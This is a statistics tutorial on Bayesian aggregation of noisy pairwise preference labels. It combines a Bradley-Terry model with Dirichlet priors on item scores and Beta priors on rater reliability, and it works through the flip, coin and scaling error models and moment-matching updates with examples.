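# Combining noisy pairwise preference labels with Dirichlet priors on items and Beta priors on raters

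## Item scores, rater reliability and the two priors

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either. Researchers who need a ranking of essays, search results or chatbot responses therefore show raters two items at a time and record which one they prefer as a pairwise label. Raters hurry, misread instructions, or find the two items hard to tell apart, so their labels contradict one another. One Bayesian way of combining these labels gives every item a score and every rater a reliability. It represents prior beliefs with a Dirichlet distribution for the scores and a Beta distribution for each reliability, then updates those beliefs as labels come in.

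Suppose there are three chatbot responses to the same question, A, B and C. Ana labels A as better than B, and Ben labels B as better than A. Chloe, who never sees A, labels B as better than C. A majority vote between A and B is tied, and one more rater would decide it by whichever response they happened to prefer.

The vote count leaves out who voted. Suppose Ana has matched the known answer on nine of ten gold questions (comparisons whose right answer the organisers know beforehand) and Ben on only five. Ben did no better than chance, so Ana's label should count for nearly everything. The count also leaves out how close the two items are in quality. If A and B are almost equally good, careful raters will split roughly evenly, so the disagreement between Ana and Ben is no evidence that either was careless. Larger panels have the same problem. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware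 LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, complain that common ways of training language models on human preferences treat a 3-to-2 vote the same as a 5-to-0 vote.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The closeness of a pair enters through the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item i a positive score θ_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

p = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j).

If A, B and C have scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then A beats B with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change these probabilities, so we can require the scores to sum to one without restricting the model.

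When A has a 0.625 probability of beating B, even attentive raters will often disagree. If five of them compare the items independently, the majority picks B about 28% of the time, and all five agree only about 10% of the time.

Because each item has a single score, comparing one pair of items also gives evidence about other pairs. The odds of A over B are 5 to 3 and those of B over C are 3 to 2. Multiplying them gives the odds of A over C, 5 to 2, even if nobody has compared A with C. Chloe's label therefore affects the disagreement between Ana and Ben, because a win for B over C is some evidence that B's score is high, and so a little evidence for B over A. Having a single score per item also means that the model cannot represent a crowd in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

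In machine learning, the same model is often written in terms of r, the logarithm of a score, as p = 1/(1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)). This is the logistic function of the difference between the two logarithms. For A and B the difference is about 0.51, which gives 0.625 again. Some papers call the model Bradley-Terry-Luce. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) traces it to earlier work by Zermelo in 1929.

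Each rater also has a reliability ρ, the probability that the rater reports the outcome of the Bradley-Terry draw rather than its opposite. A rater with ρ = 1 is fully reliable. A rater with ρ = 0.5, usually called a spammer, picks either item equally often whatever the scores. A rater with ρ near 0 nearly always reports the opposite of the draw, perhaps out of malice or because they misread "better" as "worse" in the instructions.

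Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016), in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, note that a fully reliable rater does not always prefer the item with the higher score. Such a rater considers the pair properly before giving a preference, which can go either way when the pair is close. They also interpret p as the share of the crowd that prefers i to j. Under that interpretation, a thoughtful rater in the minority is also fully reliable.

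### Beta: belief about a rater

Ben's ρ is unknown, so we estimate it with Bayesian inference. The prior is a distribution over the possible values of ρ before we see the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of ρ. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total probability is one gives the posterior, which is the distribution over ρ after we see the data.

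The Beta distribution makes this multiplication easy for a number between 0 and 1. With positive parameters μ and ν, its density is proportional to ρ^(μ−1) × (1−ρ)^(ν−1) and its mean is μ/(μ+ν). Suppose Ben's prior is Beta(4,1), with density proportional to ρ³ and mean 0.8. He then answers a gold question so easy that every fully reliable rater would get it right. If he answers correctly, the likelihood is ρ, the product is proportional to ρ⁴, and the posterior is Beta(5,1). If he answers wrongly, the likelihood is 1−ρ and the posterior is Beta(4,2). In effect, μ is a count of right answers and ν is a count of wrong ones. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when the posterior stays in the same family, as it does here.

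The larger the sum μ+ν, the less each new answer shifts the mean. Beta(4,1) has the weight of five observations, and one wrong answer lowers its mean from 0.8 to 0.67. Beta(40,10) has the same mean but the weight of 50 observations, so one wrong answer lowers its mean only to 0.78.

To read these parameters as counts of right and wrong answers, one has to subtract one from each, because the flat prior, under which every value of ρ is equally likely, is Beta(1,1). So Beta(4,1) is the belief that someone starting from the flat prior would reach after seeing three right answers and no wrong ones. That is not much evidence, and it leaves a chance of about 6% that the rater is less accurate than a coin flip. Chen, Jiao and Lin use Beta(4,1) in their simulations, both to generate raters and as the prior, on the grounds that reliable workers usually outnumber unreliable ones.

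On ordinary comparisons, nobody marks Ben right or wrong. We have to weigh his answer against the model's current estimates for the two items, so the update is approximate instead of a simple addition of whole counts.

### Dirichlet: belief about the items

The item scores θ_i are positive and sum to one, so their prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two items. It has one positive parameter α_i for each item, and its density is proportional to the product of θ_i^(α_i−1) over all items. The mean of θ_i is α_i divided by the sum of all the α's. With α = (2, 1, 1), the mean scores are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

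When all the α's are equal, the prior treats every item the same, and their shared value determines how far apart the scores are likely to be. Setting every α to 1 gives a uniform distribution over all possible sets of scores. Setting them all to 10 puts most of the probability on sets where the scores are nearly equal, while setting them all to 0.1 puts most of it on sets where one or two items hold almost the whole total.

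Practitioners usually care more about how two items compare than about either score by itself. The Dirichlet is convenient for this because the win probability of item i over item j, θ_i/(θ_i+θ_j), follows Beta(α_i, α_j), regardless of the other items' parameters. To prove this, we can draw Dirichlet scores by drawing an independent number G_k for each item from a gamma distribution with shape α_k and a common scale, then dividing each G_k by the total. The total cancels in the win probability, which leaves G_i/(G_i+G_j). A gamma variable divided by the sum of itself and a second, independent one with the same scale follows a Beta distribution whose parameters are the two shapes, here α_i and α_j.

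With an all-ones prior, every pair's win probability follows Beta(1,1), so before any labels arrive, 0.5 is no more likely than 0.9 or 0.02. This holds for any number of items, even though the average score shrinks as items are added.

Suppose some labels have moved the belief to α = (3, 2, 1), so the win probability of A over B now follows Beta(3, 2). The probability that a fully reliable rater prefers A on the next comparison is the mean, 3/5 = 0.6. The probability that A really has the higher score is the chance that a Beta(3, 2) variable exceeds one half, about 0.69. If A is only slightly better, the second probability approaches 1 as evidence accumulates, while the first can settle at a value such as 0.55. The two are easy to confuse, and someone who does so will misjudge how settled a ranking is.

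A prior that is flat on every pair is not neutral in every respect. Whelan, who writes about rating sports teams, lists four properties that a fair prior should have. Removing a team should leave the prior for the others unchanged, and the all-ones Dirichlet meets this condition. The prior should also stay the same if winning and losing are swapped, but the Dirichlet fails this test when there are three or more items. With three items and all ones, the chance that a given item scores less than a tenth of each of the others is about 4.8%, roughly three times the 1.5% chance that it scores more than ten times each of the others. A decent number of labels per item will probably outweigh this asymmetry, but it could affect the results when each item has only one or two.

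The main reason to accept the lopsidedness is that updating the Dirichlet takes little computation. Chen, Jiao and Lin considered the main rival to Bradley-Terry, the Thurstone model, in which each item's perceived quality varies around its score with a bell-shaped (normal) error. Belief about the scores is then a joint normal distribution, which by their count has K(K+1)/2 numbers to update for K items. For 100 items that is 5,050, compared with 100 for the Dirichlet. The Thurstone update also has no closed formula, so each new label would require numerical integration.

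### Where the method comes from

The treatment of raters goes back to Dawid and Skene's 1979 paper on estimating observers' error rates. In their model, each case has one true category that nobody observes, and each rater has a table of probabilities (a confusion matrix) for giving answer k when the truth is t. They fit the model with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first computes how probable each possible truth is for each case, given everyone's answers and the current tables. The second re-estimates each rater's table from that rater's answers, weighted by those probabilities. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, until the procedure settles at a local optimum that may not be the best overall.

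Weighting raters by reliability can overturn a majority vote. In one example, three raters answer a question whose two possible answers, A and B, are equally likely beforehand. The first rater is right 90% of the time and chooses A. The other two are each right 60% of the time and choose B. If A is true, the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is true, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 in favor of A.

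The Dawid-Skene model on its own gives a rater the same error table whether the two items are close in quality or far apart. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) addresses this by combining rater quality with the Bradley-Terry model in an algorithm named Crowd-BT. It replaces the table with one reliability number per rater. This loses some detail, since a table can record habits such as calling everything a tie, but it still distinguishes spammers from raters who consistently reverse their labels. Spammers' labels then drop out of the fit, while the reversed labels become useful because the model inverts them.

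Crowd-BT fits a fixed data set by maximum likelihood, with a penalty that keeps the scores finite, and turns to Bayesian updating for deciding what to ask next. Chen, Jiao and Lin kept its model of rater error and put the Dirichlet prior on the items and the Beta prior on the raters. Their purpose was to spend a limited labelling budget well. (Anyone reading the two papers side by side should watch the notation: the 2013 paper writes reliability as η, while the 2016 paper writes it as ρ and uses η for something else.)

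*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) extends the idea from fixed lists of items to reinforcement learning, where raters compare whole sequences of behaviour. Huang and colleagues returned to the full Dawid-Skene table, with a third category for ties, and applied it to preference data for language models.

Pairwise labels matter so much now because of language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which engineers first fit a network, called the reward model, whose score for each response serves as r in the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

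### Kendall's tau

Papers in this field mostly judge a ranking by Kendall's tau, which compares it with the true ranking pair by pair. If the true ranking is A, B, C and the method returns A, C, B, the two rankings agree on the order of A and B and of A and C, but not of B and C. Chen, Jiao and Lin report the share of pairs in agreement, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 2/3 in this example. The more usual definition subtracts the share in disagreement, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and gives 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The second figure is always twice the first minus one.

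The warning matters because a random ranking averages 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0 on the −1-to-1 scale. In one simulation by Chen, Jiao and Lin, accuracy on ten items passes 70% after only 20 comparisons. On the −1-to-1 scale, 70% becomes 0.4, which looks much less impressive but describes the same ranking. On either scale, tau also penalizes swapping two near-equal items as much as swapping the best item with the worst, if the best and worst are adjacent in the returned ranking.

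Chen, Jiao and Lin prove that when the posterior over the scores is a Dirichlet distribution, sorting the items by α gives the ranking with the highest expected tau. For an arbitrary posterior, finding that ranking is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

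## Choosing how rater error enters the model

Ben matched the known answer on only five of ten gold questions, which could have happened for several reasons. He may click at random. He may keep losing track of which button means "better" and answer backwards half the time. Or he may be trying hard at a task he finds difficult. Each explanation leads to a different likelihood for a label, and we have to choose a likelihood before any label can update the priors. Most papers use the flip model, the coin model or the scaling model.

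### The flip model

Crowd-BT, the 2013 algorithm of Chen and colleagues, uses the flip model. A rater can label i over j in two ways. Either the Bradley-Terry draw favours i and the rater reports it, or the draw favours j and the rater reverses it. Adding the two probabilities gives

P(i over j) = ρp + (1−ρ)(1−p).

For responses A and B, where p = 0.625, a rater with ρ = 0.8 labels A over B with probability 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.575. The same formula rearranges to

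P(i over j) = ½ + (2ρ−1)(p−½),

which makes the role of reliability easier to see. The factor 2ρ−1 multiplies the distance between p and a coin toss. It is 1 for a fully reliable rater and 0 for a spammer. For a completely reversed rater it is −1, which turns p into 1−p. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use an equivalent form but give every comparison its own weight. With one weight per rater, their likelihood becomes Crowd-BT's.

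Allowing for reversed raters makes the model ambiguous. If we replace every ρ with 1−ρ and reverse the whole ranking, every label keeps the same probability. We therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether most raters are honest under one ranking or most are reversed under the opposite ranking. A prior such as Beta(4,1) resolves the ambiguity by assuming that most raters are honest.

### The coin model

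Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the person responds uniformly at random, on the grounds that people make errors at a constant rate that does not fall to zero even when the difference in reward is extreme. This is the coin model with the same q = 0.9 for everyone. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each rater a separate q. The rater follows Bradley-Terry with probability q and otherwise tosses a fair coin:

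P(i over j) = qp + (1−q)/2 = ½ + q(p−½).

Set beside the rearranged flip model, this is the same formula with q in place of 2ρ−1. The coin model is therefore the flip model with

ρ = (1+q)/2.

A rater who guesses still matches the drawn outcome half the time, so the 10% guessing rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed corresponds to ρ = 0.95, not 0.9.

Since q runs from 0 to 1, ρ can only run from 0.5 to 1. A spammer has q = 0, and no value of q describes a rater who is usually reversed. Suppose such a rater compares ten easy pairs, each with p = 0.99, and picks the worse item every time. The flip model with ρ = 0 gives those ten labels a probability of about 0.90. The coin model fits them best with q = 0, which treats them as coin tosses and gives them a probability of about 0.001. The labels then have no effect on the ranking, whereas the flip model could have inverted and used them.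 The advantage of the coin model is that it can't produce an upside-down ranking by treating most of the raters as reversed.

Priors also need translating between the two models. A flat prior on q is equivalent to a flat prior on ρ between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.75, whereas a flat prior on ρ between 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.5.

### The scaling model

In the scaling model, a rater's competence β multiplies the difference between the log scores r of the winner and the loser:

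P(w over l) = σ(β(r_w − r_l)),

where σ is the logistic function. Nordio, Tarable and Leonardi (2023), in *Ranking a Set of Objects using Heterogeneous Workers*, derive it from a picture of how people perceive quality. The rater sees each item's quality plus some random error, then picks whichever item looks better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell shape) whose spread is 1/β, their difference follows a logistic distribution and the formula above drops out. Normal errors give the Thurstone version instead.

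A rater with β = 1 follows Bradley-Terry exactly, a spammer has β = 0, and a completely reversed rater has β = −1, which gives the same probabilities as ρ = 0 in the flip model. Noisy perception can't produce a negative β, because blurring two items never makes the worse one look better on average. Nordio and colleagues therefore allow only positive values. Chen and colleagues rejected an earlier model of this kind because it could not separate spammers from malicious raters. Their objection doesn't apply if β can be negative. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* gives raters signed coefficients, and the simulations in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) include a setting where three of nine users have negative accuracy.

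The scaling model can also describe a rater who is more accurate than the Bradley-Terry baseline. On a pair with p = 0.55, an expert with β = 5 picks the better item 73% of the time. In the flip model, no rater can exceed 55% on that pair, because even a perfect rater only reports the Bradley-Terry draw.

The drawback is that the labels determine only the product of β and the score difference, so doubling every β and halving every r leaves the label probabilities unchanged. Requiring the scores θ to sum to one doesn't fix the scale, because we can halve all the logarithms and then rescale the scores to sum to one again. A β of 0.6 therefore has no meaning by itself unless we set the scale by some convention. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this by fixing the spread of the rewards after each round of fitting and adjusting the β's to compensate.

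### Close pairs and easy pairs

The table gives the probability that a rater picks the better item, for a close pair, an easy pair and a very easy one.

| Rater | p = 0.55 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully reliable (ρ = 1, q = 1 or β = 1) | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| Careless, flip or coin (ρ = 0.8, q = 0.6) | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Less competent, scaling (β = 0.6) | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.996 |
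| Spammer (ρ = 0.5, q = 0 or β = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Completely reversed (ρ = 0 or β = −1; no coin version) | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The careless rater and the less competent one are indistinguishable on the close pair. When the difference d in log scores is small, σ(d) is roughly ½ + d/4, so the flip model gives ½ + (2ρ−1)d/4 and the scaling model gives ½ + βd/4. These are equal when β = 2ρ−1. On easy pairs, the careless rater picks the worse item about 20% of the time however obvious the difference is, while the less competent rater's error rate falls from 6% to 0.4% and keeps falling as the difference grows.

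The choice also determines how much one misclick can distort the scores, which is a concern if otherwise good raters occasionally slip. Suppose a rater misclicks on the very easy pair. In the flip model with ρ = 0.8, a single label can favour one ordering over the other by odds of at most 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. In the scaling model with β = 0.6, the wrong label counts about 250 to 1 against the correct gap, so the fit will pull the two scores together.

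Even two fully reliable raters disagree 49.5% of the time when p = 0.55, and 2% of the time when p = 0.99, because each label is a random draw. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) also separates this chance variation from the errors that poor work adds.

A raw error rate is therefore a poor measure of a rater. Even a careful rater who happens to receive only close pairs will look like a spammer. Luo and colleagues calculate how little we can learn from a single label. Suppose we know the true scores and want to decide whether a rater reported or reversed the draw, with both equally likely beforehand. For p above one half, the best possible guess is wrong with probability 1−p, which is 45% on the close pair and 1% on the easy one.

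Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found the same pattern with language models as the raters. They had six models judge pairs from two collections of texts, showed each pair in both orders, and counted how often the model gave the same verdict both times. Consistency on the quarter of pairs furthest apart in quality had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well a model's overall ranking matched the human one, compared with 0.25 for consistency on the closest quarter. With twelve data points the exact figures are uncertain, but only the correlation for the furthest pairs remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

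### Plotting errors against the score gap

These differences suggest checking the choice of model by sorting each rater's comparisons by the estimated difference in log scores, dividing them into bins, and plotting the share of labels in each bin that favour the lower-scoring item. The scores are best estimated from the other raters' labels, because a rater's own mistakes pull the scores towards agreeing with them and make the rater look more accurate.

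Every curve starts near 50% at a gap of zero. A fully reliable rater's curve drops quickly towards zero. In the scaling model with a β between 0 and 1, the curve drops more slowly but still approaches zero. In the flip model with ρ above one half, it levels off at 1−ρ. A reversed rater's curve climbs towards 1−ρ in the flip model and 100% in the scaling model. A spammer's curve stays flat at 50%.

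Psychologists who study perception have long drawn such plots, with the share of correct answers on the vertical axis and the strength of a sound or image on the horizontal. They call a moment of inattention a lapse. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* treats a lapse in a two-choice task as a guess that is right half the time, which squashes the curve vertically. According to *Psychophysical measurements in children*, a lapse rate of 5% lowers the ceiling from 100% correct to 97.5%. This is the coin model with q = 0.95 and ρ = 0.975.

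The plot can mislead if it doesn't extend to easy enough pairs. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as lapses only the errors that remain where the curve has flattened out, because errors on the easiest items tested may instead reflect low sensitivity or too narrow a range. The same can happen with pairwise labels. On a pair with p = 0.99, a flip-model rater with ρ = 0.95 and a scaling-model rater with β = 0.6 both err about 6% of the time. If that is the easiest pair in the data, the last bin won't distinguish the two models. Their error rates differ somewhat more at p = 0.8, where the flip-model rater errs 23% of the time and the scaling-model rater 30%. At p = 0.9999, the rates are 5% and 0.4%.

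We also need enough labels. A rater with ρ = 0.95 has a 36% chance of getting twenty very easy pairs in a row right, and it takes about 59 such pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error. In the reading-difficulty study by Chen and colleagues, each rater could contribute at most 40 judgments, on randomly chosen pairs. With data like that, we can pool raters to choose the model and make individual plots only for raters with many labels. We can also include very easy pairs deliberately. Perception researchers call these catch trials, and they serve the same purpose as gold questions.

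If the pooled curve falls slowly and also levels off above zero, the crowd has both problems. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, gives its simulated teachers both by scaling the reward difference and then flipping the resulting preference with a small probability. Fitting the scaling factor and flip probability for every real rater is harder, because a shallow slope and a raised floor look alike without labels on very easy pairs.

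### Raters who follow the screen

An inattentive person doesn't necessarily toss a fair coin. Many click on whatever is on the left. FactorBT, the model that Bugakova and colleagues propose, replaces the fair coin with one whose bias depends on features of the task that should be irrelevant, such as screen position or background design:

P(i over j) = qp + (1−q)b, with b = σ(x·v).

Here x indicates which of the two items has each feature, and v contains the rater's sensitivity to each feature. When v is zero, b is one half and FactorBT reduces to the coin model.

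A rater with q = 0.3 might click left whenever they aren't paying attention. If the items swap sides at random, the coin model matches the rater's average behaviour but treats all the labels alike, and none can count for more than 0.65 to 0.35, or about 1.9 to 1. FactorBT distinguishes labels for the left-hand item from labels for the right-hand item. This rater clicks right only after a real comparison, so a label for the right-hand item deserves the full weight of a reliable rater's label, while a label for the left-hand item means very little. If the sides aren't random, the coin model does worse, because it attributes the left-hand item's advantage to its quality.

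Bugakova and colleagues tested this on the reading-difficulty labels by adding simulated raters who always chose the first passage, until there were as many simulated raters as real ones. Of the methods they compared, only FactorBT kept its accuracy. Its advantage was less clear on a set of search-result comparisons, where half of the added spammers favoured the left side and half favoured one search engine. Crowd-BT looked more stable there, although it doesn't model biases. They left the reason as an open question.

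FactorBT also assumes that a rater falls back on screen position equally often for close and easy pairs, but results from the language-model judges contradict this. In Brocai and Becker's study, one small model, Gemma-3-4B, kept its verdict after a swap on 46% of the furthest pairs but only 9% of the closest, and whenever its verdict changed, it had favoured the text shown first. If it had ignored the texts at a constant rate, the 46% would imply that it kept its verdict on at least 35% of the closest pairs. A bias that changes the verdict only when the items are close is better modelled as a constant added to the difference in scores. Bugakova and colleagues describe a linear model from 2016 that does this, though it performed poorly in their tests.

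### Matching the model to the raters and the prior

The flip model is a sensible starting point for an anonymous crowd, where some people may misread the instructions or want something different from everyone else. The coin model suits raters who sometimes lose attention but whom nobody suspects of answering backwards. If all the raters are attentive and differ mainly in expertise, as with students and specialists judging medical answers, the scaling model describes them better. FactorBT is worth the extra parameters when the organisers have recorded where each item appeared on the screen and the plot shows a floor that differs between left and right.

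The prior on raters narrows the choice further. ρ and q are probabilities, so a Beta prior fits them directly. Aczel and colleagues put one on q, and Chen and colleagues put one on reliability in the Bayesian version of Crowd-BT. (Aczel and colleagues describe Crowd-BT as having Gaussian priors on raters and scaling factors in the likelihood. The 2013 Crowd-BT paper has neither, and the "Crowd-BT" in Aczel and colleagues' experiments is a later Google Research implementation.) The β of the scaling model can be negative and has no natural upper limit, so Shejole and colleagues give it a Gaussian prior. Multiplying the likelihood by a Beta prior stretched to cover −1 to 1 would not give a simple result, because β is inside an exponential.

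In the flip model, by contrast, the likelihood is a sum of two terms, one proportional to ρ and the other to 1−ρ. Multiplying a Beta(μ, ν) prior by this likelihood gives a weighted sum of Beta(μ+1, ν), the posterior if we knew the rater had reported the draw, and Beta(μ, ν+1), the posterior if we knew the rater had reversed it.

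## Updating both beliefs from one label

The weights in that sum depend on the items as well as the rater. Suppose a new rater, Dana, labels A over B. Our prior for her reliability is Beta(4,1), and our prior for the three responses is the all-ones Dirichlet. Either A won the Bradley-Terry draw and Dana reported it, or B won and she reversed it. We can't tell which happened, so we average the updates the two cases would imply, weighted by their probabilities.

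### The agreement weight

From here on, i is the item the rater picked and j is the other one. The rater's prior is Beta(μ, ν) and the items' prior is a Dirichlet with parameters α. We write s for α_i + α_j, and α_0 for the sum of all the α's.

Before the label arrives, our beliefs about the rater and the items are independent. The probability that i wins the draw and the rater reports it is therefore the mean of ρ times the mean of p:

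μ/(μ+ν) × α_i/s.

The probability that j wins the draw and the rater reverses it is

ν/(μ+ν) × α_j/s.

Together these make up the whole probability of the label i over j. The agreement weight η is the share of that probability that comes from honest reporting:

η = μα_i / (μα_i + να_j).

The formula is easier to remember as odds:

η/(1−η) = (μ/ν) × (α_i/α_j).

The odds that the label matches the draw are the odds that the rater reports honestly, multiplied by the odds that i beats j. For Dana's label these are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, so η is 0.8. If our prior odds that A was stronger had been 3 to 1, the odds of a match would be 12 to 1 and η would be 0.92. If she had picked the other item under that prior, the odds would be 4 to 3 and η would be 0.57.

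The exact posterior is a mixture of two parts:

- With weight η, the label matches the draw. The rater's distribution becomes Beta(μ+1, ν), and the items' distribution is the prior multiplied by p and rescaled.
- With weight 1−η, the rater reversed the draw. The rater's distribution becomes Beta(μ, ν+1), and the items' distribution is the prior multiplied by 1−p and rescaled.

Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016) define η slightly differently. They fix the order of the two items in advance, and their η is the probability that the first item won the draw, whichever one the rater picked. If the rater picked the second item, their η equals one minus the agreement weight. Always writing the rater's pick as i avoids this case.

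The coin model has a similar weight, which Aczel and colleagues call γ. It is the probability that the rater followed Bradley-Terry on this comparison and did not guess:

γ = qp / (qp + (1−q)/2).

The weights γ and η are not interchangeable, because η also counts lucky guesses, which match the draw without following it. For known q and p, η = γ + (1−γ)p. For example, a rater with q = 0.6 has ρ = 0.8, and on an even pair γ is 0.6 and η is 0.8.

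### Why the items' posterior is not a Dirichlet

The rater's side of each part is still a Beta distribution. The items' side is a Dirichlet only when there are just two items.

A Dirichlet density is a product of powers of the individual scores. Multiplying it by p = θ_i/(θ_i+θ_j) raises the power of θ_i by one, which alone would leave it a Dirichlet, but it also divides by θ_i+θ_j, and no choice of α can reproduce that factor. With only two items, the scores sum to one, so the denominator is one and the result is still a Dirichlet.

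The denominator is there because the label carries information about the ratio of θ_i to θ_j but not about their sum. Dana's comparison of A with B therefore gives no information about their combined share of the total. Counting her label as one win by adding 1 to A's parameter would be wrong even if she were fully reliable. It would change Dir(1,1,1) to Dir(2,1,1) and lower C's mean score from 0.333 to 0.25, even though C was not part of the comparison.

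Let S = θ_i+θ_j be the combined score of items i and j, and let p = θ_i/S be i's share of it. Under a Dirichlet prior, S and p are independent, S has mean s/α_0, and p follows Beta(α_i, α_j). The label updates the distribution of p to Beta(α_i+1, α_j) if it matches the draw, or to Beta(α_i, α_j+1) if the rater reversed the draw. Neither case changes the distribution of S or of how the other items divide the remainder.

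The exact posterior can quickly become too large to compute with, because each new label can double the number of parts in the mixture. Twenty labels could produce over a million parts, each with its own denominators, and the reading-difficulty data that Chen, Jiao and Lin used has 7,898 labels.

### Moment matching

After each label, the method replaces the exact posterior with a single Dirichlet for the items and a single Beta for the rater. Each replacement must agree with the exact posterior on certain averages, called moments, so the technique is known as moment matching.

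A Dirichlet over K items has K parameters, so it can satisfy K conditions. Matching the mean score of every item takes K−1 of them, since the last mean follows from the others. The remaining condition sets how concentrated the distribution is. Chen, Jiao and Lin use it to match the expected sum of the squared scores, because a single Dirichlet generally can't match every item's squared score separately.

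The new means follow from the split between S and p. Averaging the two possible updates of p gives it a mean of (α_i+η)/(s+1). Multiplying by the mean of S gives the new mean scores:

m_i = (α_i + η)s / (α_0(s+1))

m_j = (α_j + 1 − η)s / (α_0(s+1))

m_k = α_k/α_0 for every other item k.

For the means, the label counts as a fraction η of a win for i and 1−η of a win for j. Integrating over the scores directly, as in the paper's appendix, gives the same formulas.

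Checking that the new means sum to one is a useful test of any code. It would catch an easy mistake in the loser's formula, which in the paper's longer form has one term with α_j and another with α_j+1. In Dana's case, writing α_i instead of α_j+1 gives means that sum to 0.956.

Next comes the expected sum of squared scores, D. The paper's expression has a separate term for each item under each explanation of the label. Collecting them gives

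D = [ s/(s+2) × Q + R ] / (α_0(α_0+1)),

where

Q = α_i(α_i+1) + α_j(α_j+1) + 2η(α_i+1) + 2(1−η)(α_j+1)

and R is the sum of α_k(α_k+1) over the items that the rater did not compare. If M is the sum of the squares of the new means, the new total of the parameters is

α_0′ = (1 − D) / (D − M),

and each new parameter is α_k′ = m_k α_0′. The denominator, D − M, is the sum of the variances of all the scores. The less uncertain we are about the scores, the smaller it is and the larger the parameters become.

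The rater's Beta has two parameters, so two conditions settle it. The new mean is

E = (μ + η) / (μ + ν + 1).

The other condition matches the expected value of ρ² + (1−ρ)², which is

F = [ μ(μ+1) + ν(ν+1) + 2η(μ+1) + 2(1−η)(ν+1) ] / ((μ+ν+1)(μ+ν+2)).

Once the means agree, matching F is the same as matching the variance. The new total is

μ′ + ν′ = (1 − F) / (F − E² − (1−E)²),

of which μ′ takes the share E and ν′ the share 1−E. Every other rater's distribution stays as it was.

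These updates don't need an iterative solver. Chen, Jiao and Lin wanted to choose each comparison based on the previous answer, and they point out that paid workers may leave if they have to wait between tasks. They considered variational inference, which searches for the closest approximating distribution, but it would require running an optimiser after every label. Gibbs sampling, which draws each unknown in turn given the others, was also too slow because the distributions involved are hard to sample from. However, they could not bound the error in their own approximation, which can build up over many labels.

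### Dana's label, step by step

For Dana's label, α_A = α_B = α_C = 1, so s = 2 and α_0 = 3. We already have η = 0.8. The new means are

m_A = 1.8 × 2 / (3 × 3) = 0.400

m_B = 1.2 × 2 / (3 × 3) = 0.267

m_C = 1/3 = 0.333.

Then Q = 2 + 2 + 3.2 + 0.8 = 8 and R = 2, so D = (0.5 × 8 + 2)/12 = 0.5. The squared means sum to M = 0.342. The new total is 0.5/0.158 = 3.169, and multiplying it by the means gives parameters of about 1.268 for A, 0.845 for B and 1.056 for C.

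Dana's mean stays at (4 + 0.8)/6 = 0.8 and F stays at 30.8/42 = 0.733, so her distribution is still Beta(4,1).

If Dana were known to be fully reliable, η would be 1, the means would be 0.444, 0.222 and 0.333, and the parameters would be 1.565, 0.783 and 1.174. A's mean would rise by 0.111 instead of 0.067. Allowing for a 20% chance of reversal therefore reduces the label's effect by 40%, matching the factor 2ρ−1 = 0.6 in the flip model.

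In both cases C's parameter rises above 1, although nobody has compared C with anything. C's mean score is still one third, but its parameter is that mean multiplied by the total of all the parameters, and the total has grown because the label made us slightly more certain about the scores overall. A Dirichlet has only one total, so the extra certainty applies to every item. B's parameter falls below its starting value, which could not happen if the parameters were counts of wins.

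In the exact posterior, the label leaves the distribution of C's score unchanged, with a variance of 0.056. The approximation lowers this variance to 0.053, which makes us slightly too sure of C's score. It also leaves us slightly too unsure about A against B, giving the win probability a variance of 0.077 instead of 0.073.

The approximation is more accurate for the means. After one label, it always gives the exact win probability for the pair that the rater compared, which is 0.6 here. For A over C, it gives 0.545, while the exact value is 0.548.

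Moment matching can also lower the total. Suppose earlier labels have moved the items to α = (3, 2, 1), so A is rated highest and C lowest, and Dana now compares A with C. The table shows both possible answers alongside her original label.

| Items before (A, B, C) | Dana's label | η | Items after (A, B, C) | Dana after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | A over B | 0.80 | 1.27, 0.85, 1.06 | Beta(4, 1) |
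| 3, 2, 1 | A over C | 0.92 | 3.28, 2.09, 0.90 | Beta(4.50, 0.98) |
| 3, 2, 1 | C over A | 0.57 | 2.71, 1.98, 1.24 | Beta(3.59, 1.12) |

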